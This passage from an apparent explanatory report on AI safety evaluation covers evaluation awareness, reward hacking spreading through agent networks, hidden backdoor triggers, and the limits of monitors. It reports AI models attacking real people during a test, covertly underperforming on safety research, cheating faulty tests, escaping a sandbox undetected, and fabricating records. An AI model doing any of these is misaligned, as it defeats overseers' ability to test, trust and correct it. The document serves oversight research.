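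The distance depends on both the 96% and how often the model has the same suspicion in real use. If the model were suspicious in 20% of real conversations, the distance would be at least 0.76. If it were suspicious in 90%, this measure would show a distance of only 0.06, because the model would be suspicious almost everywhere.

OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations from real use, taken from anonymised logs of Codex, the company's programming tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. The two rates therefore differ by at least 33.5 percentage points for every model, so a model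 with no failures in the test could still fail in a third of real cases.

How often a model writes that it suspects a test probably understates the gap between test conditions and real use, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text, and its use on Claude Opus 4.6 before release. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, in 10 of 16 evaluations the tool found signs that the model recognised the test in more than 5% of cases. In most of the 16, the model almost never mentioned a test.

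According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. The company concludes that this could make behavioural tests weaker evidence of how a model will act in the real world. More realistic tests may help, but Anthropic concedes that its methods for measuring whether models recognise tests are also imperfect.

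Training may also strengthen models' tendency to consider whether they are being tested. OpenAI found that o3 and newer OpenAI models reasoned about grading, rewards and oversight more often as they went through training that aimed only at capabilities. More capable models also notice more flaws in a simulated environment, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next.

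### Which way behaviour changes

Hsu and Arnesen found that models behaved worse when they suspected a test, the opposite of what most people would expect. Their test checked whether agents respected warnings they came across during a task. All six models did so less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain this. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, it succeeded in only 22.8%, presumably because it took the warning for an attack. Models that guess correctly might just be more careful in general, so Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment in which they varied what they told the models. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made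 no significant difference, but telling it the correct aim raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong aim lowered it. The test cases matched real ones only approximately, and six models are a small sample.

In an earlier experiment, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deception, edited models' written reasoning to remove or insert the idea that they were being tested. *AI safety at the frontier* reports that, as expected, removing the idea raised the rate of covert rule-breaking from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting it lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An overseer therefore cannot assume that test results are always too good or always too bad, or correct them by a fixed amount.

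Anthropic has published how often awareness of being tested affected Mythos 5.2's decisions, but apparently not in which direction. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites the company's finding that readings of the model's internal activity linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the model would have chosen without that awareness. A model that complies only because it suspects a test is far more worrying than one that flags a suspected test but would have acted the same way anyway.

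Models can also mistake real use for a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by AISI, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model thought nothing was real.

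Tests can be useful even when the bound guarantees nothing. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models that scored better on the warnings test also tended to do better in real use. Each model failed more often in the test than in real use, but the test still helped to rank them.

A model's behaviour can depend on the stated purpose of a task, as well as on whether it suspects a test. OpenAI gave its GPT-6 Astra model matched coding tasks, some presented as safety research and others as capabilities work. Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria on the safety versions and about 16% on the capabilities versions, according to thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. One of the researchers wrote that they had no evidence of a deliberate strategy, and suggested that the model treated the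 tasks as suspicious but avoided refusing them openly. A coding test with no tasks presented as safety research could not have revealed the difference, however large the test was.

### Agents that see each other's work

Developers mostly test AI agents one at a time but increasingly use them in teams. The 17 experiments in Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), which involved about 20,000 agents, show how much this difference can matter. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests of their code was faulty, so correct code failed it. Honest agents could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, while cheating agents broke their instructions by writing code to pass the faulty test.

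Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the record showed only honest work. The model and the rule were the same in both cases.

Even when agents rarely see another agent's cheat accepted, those cases can cause most of the failures. Suppose an agent cheats in 1 in 1,000 tasks when alone but reacts to an accepted cheat as strongly as Vaid's agents did. If it sees an accepted cheat in 1% of tasks in use, it will cheat in 1.04% of tasks overall, about ten times the rate measured in testing.

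That 1% can also grow, because every new cheat becomes an example for others. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, with no label showing whether the system had accepted it. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

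Like conversations from the same user, agents in the same network are not independent. The 3,072 agents therefore amount to a sample of 12 networks for estimating how often such outbreaks start. If none of 12 unmanipulated networks had an outbreak, the 95% upper bound on the share of networks with one would still be 22%.

Rejecting cheats offered only limited protection. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, and nearly all of them were marked as rejected in the record. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents who saw these cheats there also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better, keeping cheating in the networks at 12% instead of 30%.

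Even agents working alone cheated. 30 of 68 did so because of one sentence in their instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Only 4 of 68 agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated. An overseer who tested a model with one set of instructions would know little about how it behaves with the other.

It is unclear how far these results extend. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results do not show how often outbreaks would start in real use. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was visible to it.

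### Hidden triggers

In the most extreme case, a model behaves well on almost all inputs and fails only when a particular *trigger* is present, such as a password or an unusual combination of ordinary features. If someone built this behaviour in on purpose, it is a *backdoor*.

Suppose the trigger consists of k independent features, each present in half of all conversations. A random conversation then contains the trigger with probability 2⁻ᵏ. It takes 2ᵏ conversations on average to reach the first one that contains it, and each added feature doubles that number.

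| Features (k) | Conversations with the trigger | Needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Time at 1.2 billion conversations a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | about 3,070 | 1.5 seconds |
| 20 | 1 in a million | 3.1 million | 26 minutes |
| 30 | 1 in a billion | 3.2 billion | 2.7 weeks |
| 40 | 1 in a trillion | 3.3 trillion | 53 years |

With ten features, this is essentially the running example. With 40, the overseer would have to label all of OpenAI's traffic correctly for half a century. But a person who knows the trigger can use it in every conversation, so the prevalence in ordinary traffic doesn't indicate how much harm they can do.

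Sampling methods that rely on partial progress towards a failure do not help when a model fails only if the prompt contains an exact password, because a nearly correct password has no effect on its replies.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

An overseer may not need to find the trigger in advance if it can recognise the trigger when it arrives and block the model's reply. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse when this is possible. They consider functions that answer yes or no to each input, and imagine the following game.

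1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from a given class.
2. Chance selects one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give the opposite answer on the trigger, but may differ from the original on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to decide which.

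The defender can inspect the function completely and run it on other inputs, but has no clean copy for comparison.

The trigger must be random, and the attacker must choose the original function before seeing the trigger. Otherwise the attacker could make the two cases look the same. For example, if the class contains the functions that answer yes to exactly one input, an attacker who already knew the trigger could choose an original function that answers yes only to the trigger, and a backdoored one that answers yes only to some other random input. In both cases, the defender would almost always receive a function that answers yes to one random input, together with a different input, to which it answers no.

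If the defender has unlimited computing power, the outcome depends almost entirely on the class's VC dimension, d, a measure of flexibility that also determines how many examples a learner needs. The defender's best achievable chance of winning is 1 minus a constant multiple of dε, or one half, whichever is larger, so the defender can win almost every time if ε is small compared with 1/d.

The defender wins by learning what the function ought to do. The defender runs the function on about 1/(5ε) random inputs, few enough that they probably include none of the altered ones, and uses only these answers to predict the answer to the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times with new random inputs, and concludes that the suspicious input is a trigger if most predictions differ from the function's actual answer. With d = 1,000 and ε equal to one in a million, the defender is provably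 right about 98.5% of the time.

Rarer failures are easier to find in this game, unlike in almost every earlier calculation, because a backdoor that changes fewer answers leaves more of the original function for the defender to learn from. The defender also needs no human labels, because it can use the function's outputs as labels.

The defence fails when the class of functions is too flexible. If they can answer yes or no in any combination on d equally likely inputs, the attacker can reverse one answer (so ε = 1/d), and the other d − 1 answers give no evidence that it is wrong. Large neural networks can have very large VC dimensions, so the theorem may guarantee nothing for them even when the trigger is very rare.

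Real defenders also have limited computing power, and the general strategy can take far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues prove that any class that an efficient algorithm can learn also has an efficient defence. They show that the reverse is false by constructing a class of random functions that is trivial to defend but that no efficient algorithm can learn. Any two functions in this class differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker cannot find a backdoored function that differs from the original on only a few.

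Decision trees are a more natural example of a class that is easier to defend than to learn. A decision tree answers by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. A uniformly random input reaches a given answer t questions deep with probability 2⁻ᵗ, so a backdoor that affects very few inputs needs a long series of questions. Ordinary inputs rarely need so many. In a tree with 1,000 possible answers, at most about one random input in a million needs 30 or more. The defender can count the questions and raise an alarm when there are too many.

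Christiano and colleagues prove, under common cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing whether a program has been altered if the class of possible programs includes all logical circuits of moderate size. This is because an attacker can scramble such a circuit to hide the change. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022, also under cryptographic assumptions, that someone can plant a backdoor in a model that no feasible computation can detect from the model alone.

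Neural networks can simulate logical circuits, so no efficient defence can work for all of them. But the proofs assume an attacker who designs the function deliberately, so they do not show that ordinary training produces backdoors this well hidden.

### Evidence beyond ratings

An overseer who suspects that a particular condition makes failures more likely can give a model the same tasks with and without that condition and compare the failure rates. If the condition raises the rate from 0.1% to 1%, about 1,060 runs with it and as many without it are enough to detect the difference with 80% power. But this works only for conditions that someone has thought of.

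Replaying real conversations tests models under conditions that nobody had to think of. OpenAI removes identifying details from past conversations and has a new model continue them. This makes testing more like real use, but differences remain because another AI model has to simulate any tool responses, and inconsistencies in the simulated responses can reveal that the situation is artificial. OpenAI also gives AI auditors large amounts of computing power to search for conditions under which a model misbehaves. The auditors have found models that used other people's credentials or fabricated records to replace lost data. Like the cases a human red team finds, these don't show how often the misbehaviour occurs.

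The reasoning that many models write before they act is another source of evidence, but it is becoming less dependable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's findings, that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the previous limit was about six minutes.

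Watching only a model's actions has limits too. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected version, Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs. The monitor still caught nearly all escapes that required the most complex actions.

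These trends are one reason Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, has changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on safety uses likely to matter within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model does not put into words. The tools that translate internal activity into text have improved enough to form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

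The way these tools work explains some of that caution. In the method by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, one model describes a list of internal activity values in text, and a second model tries to recover the values from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate recovery but does not directly reward true descriptions. The descriptions still became more informative during training. In a benchmark where AI auditors had to find what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, auditors with the tool did better than those without it.

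When harm is rare, a monitor of a model's internal activity may raise mostly false alarms, as any other judge may. But it can respond to the cause of a failure even when the model's answers look perfect. For example, if a model passes a test only because it recognises the test, its internal activity may show that recognition.

If a test lacks the trigger for a failure, the mechanism behind the failure may stay inactive, so the overseer has to examine the model's stored parameters. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons in retrained open models with the same neurons in the original versions. The differences helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including planted backdoors, without needing to hit on the trigger by chance. The comparison requires a copy of the original model, which developers usually have but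 outside auditors often lack.
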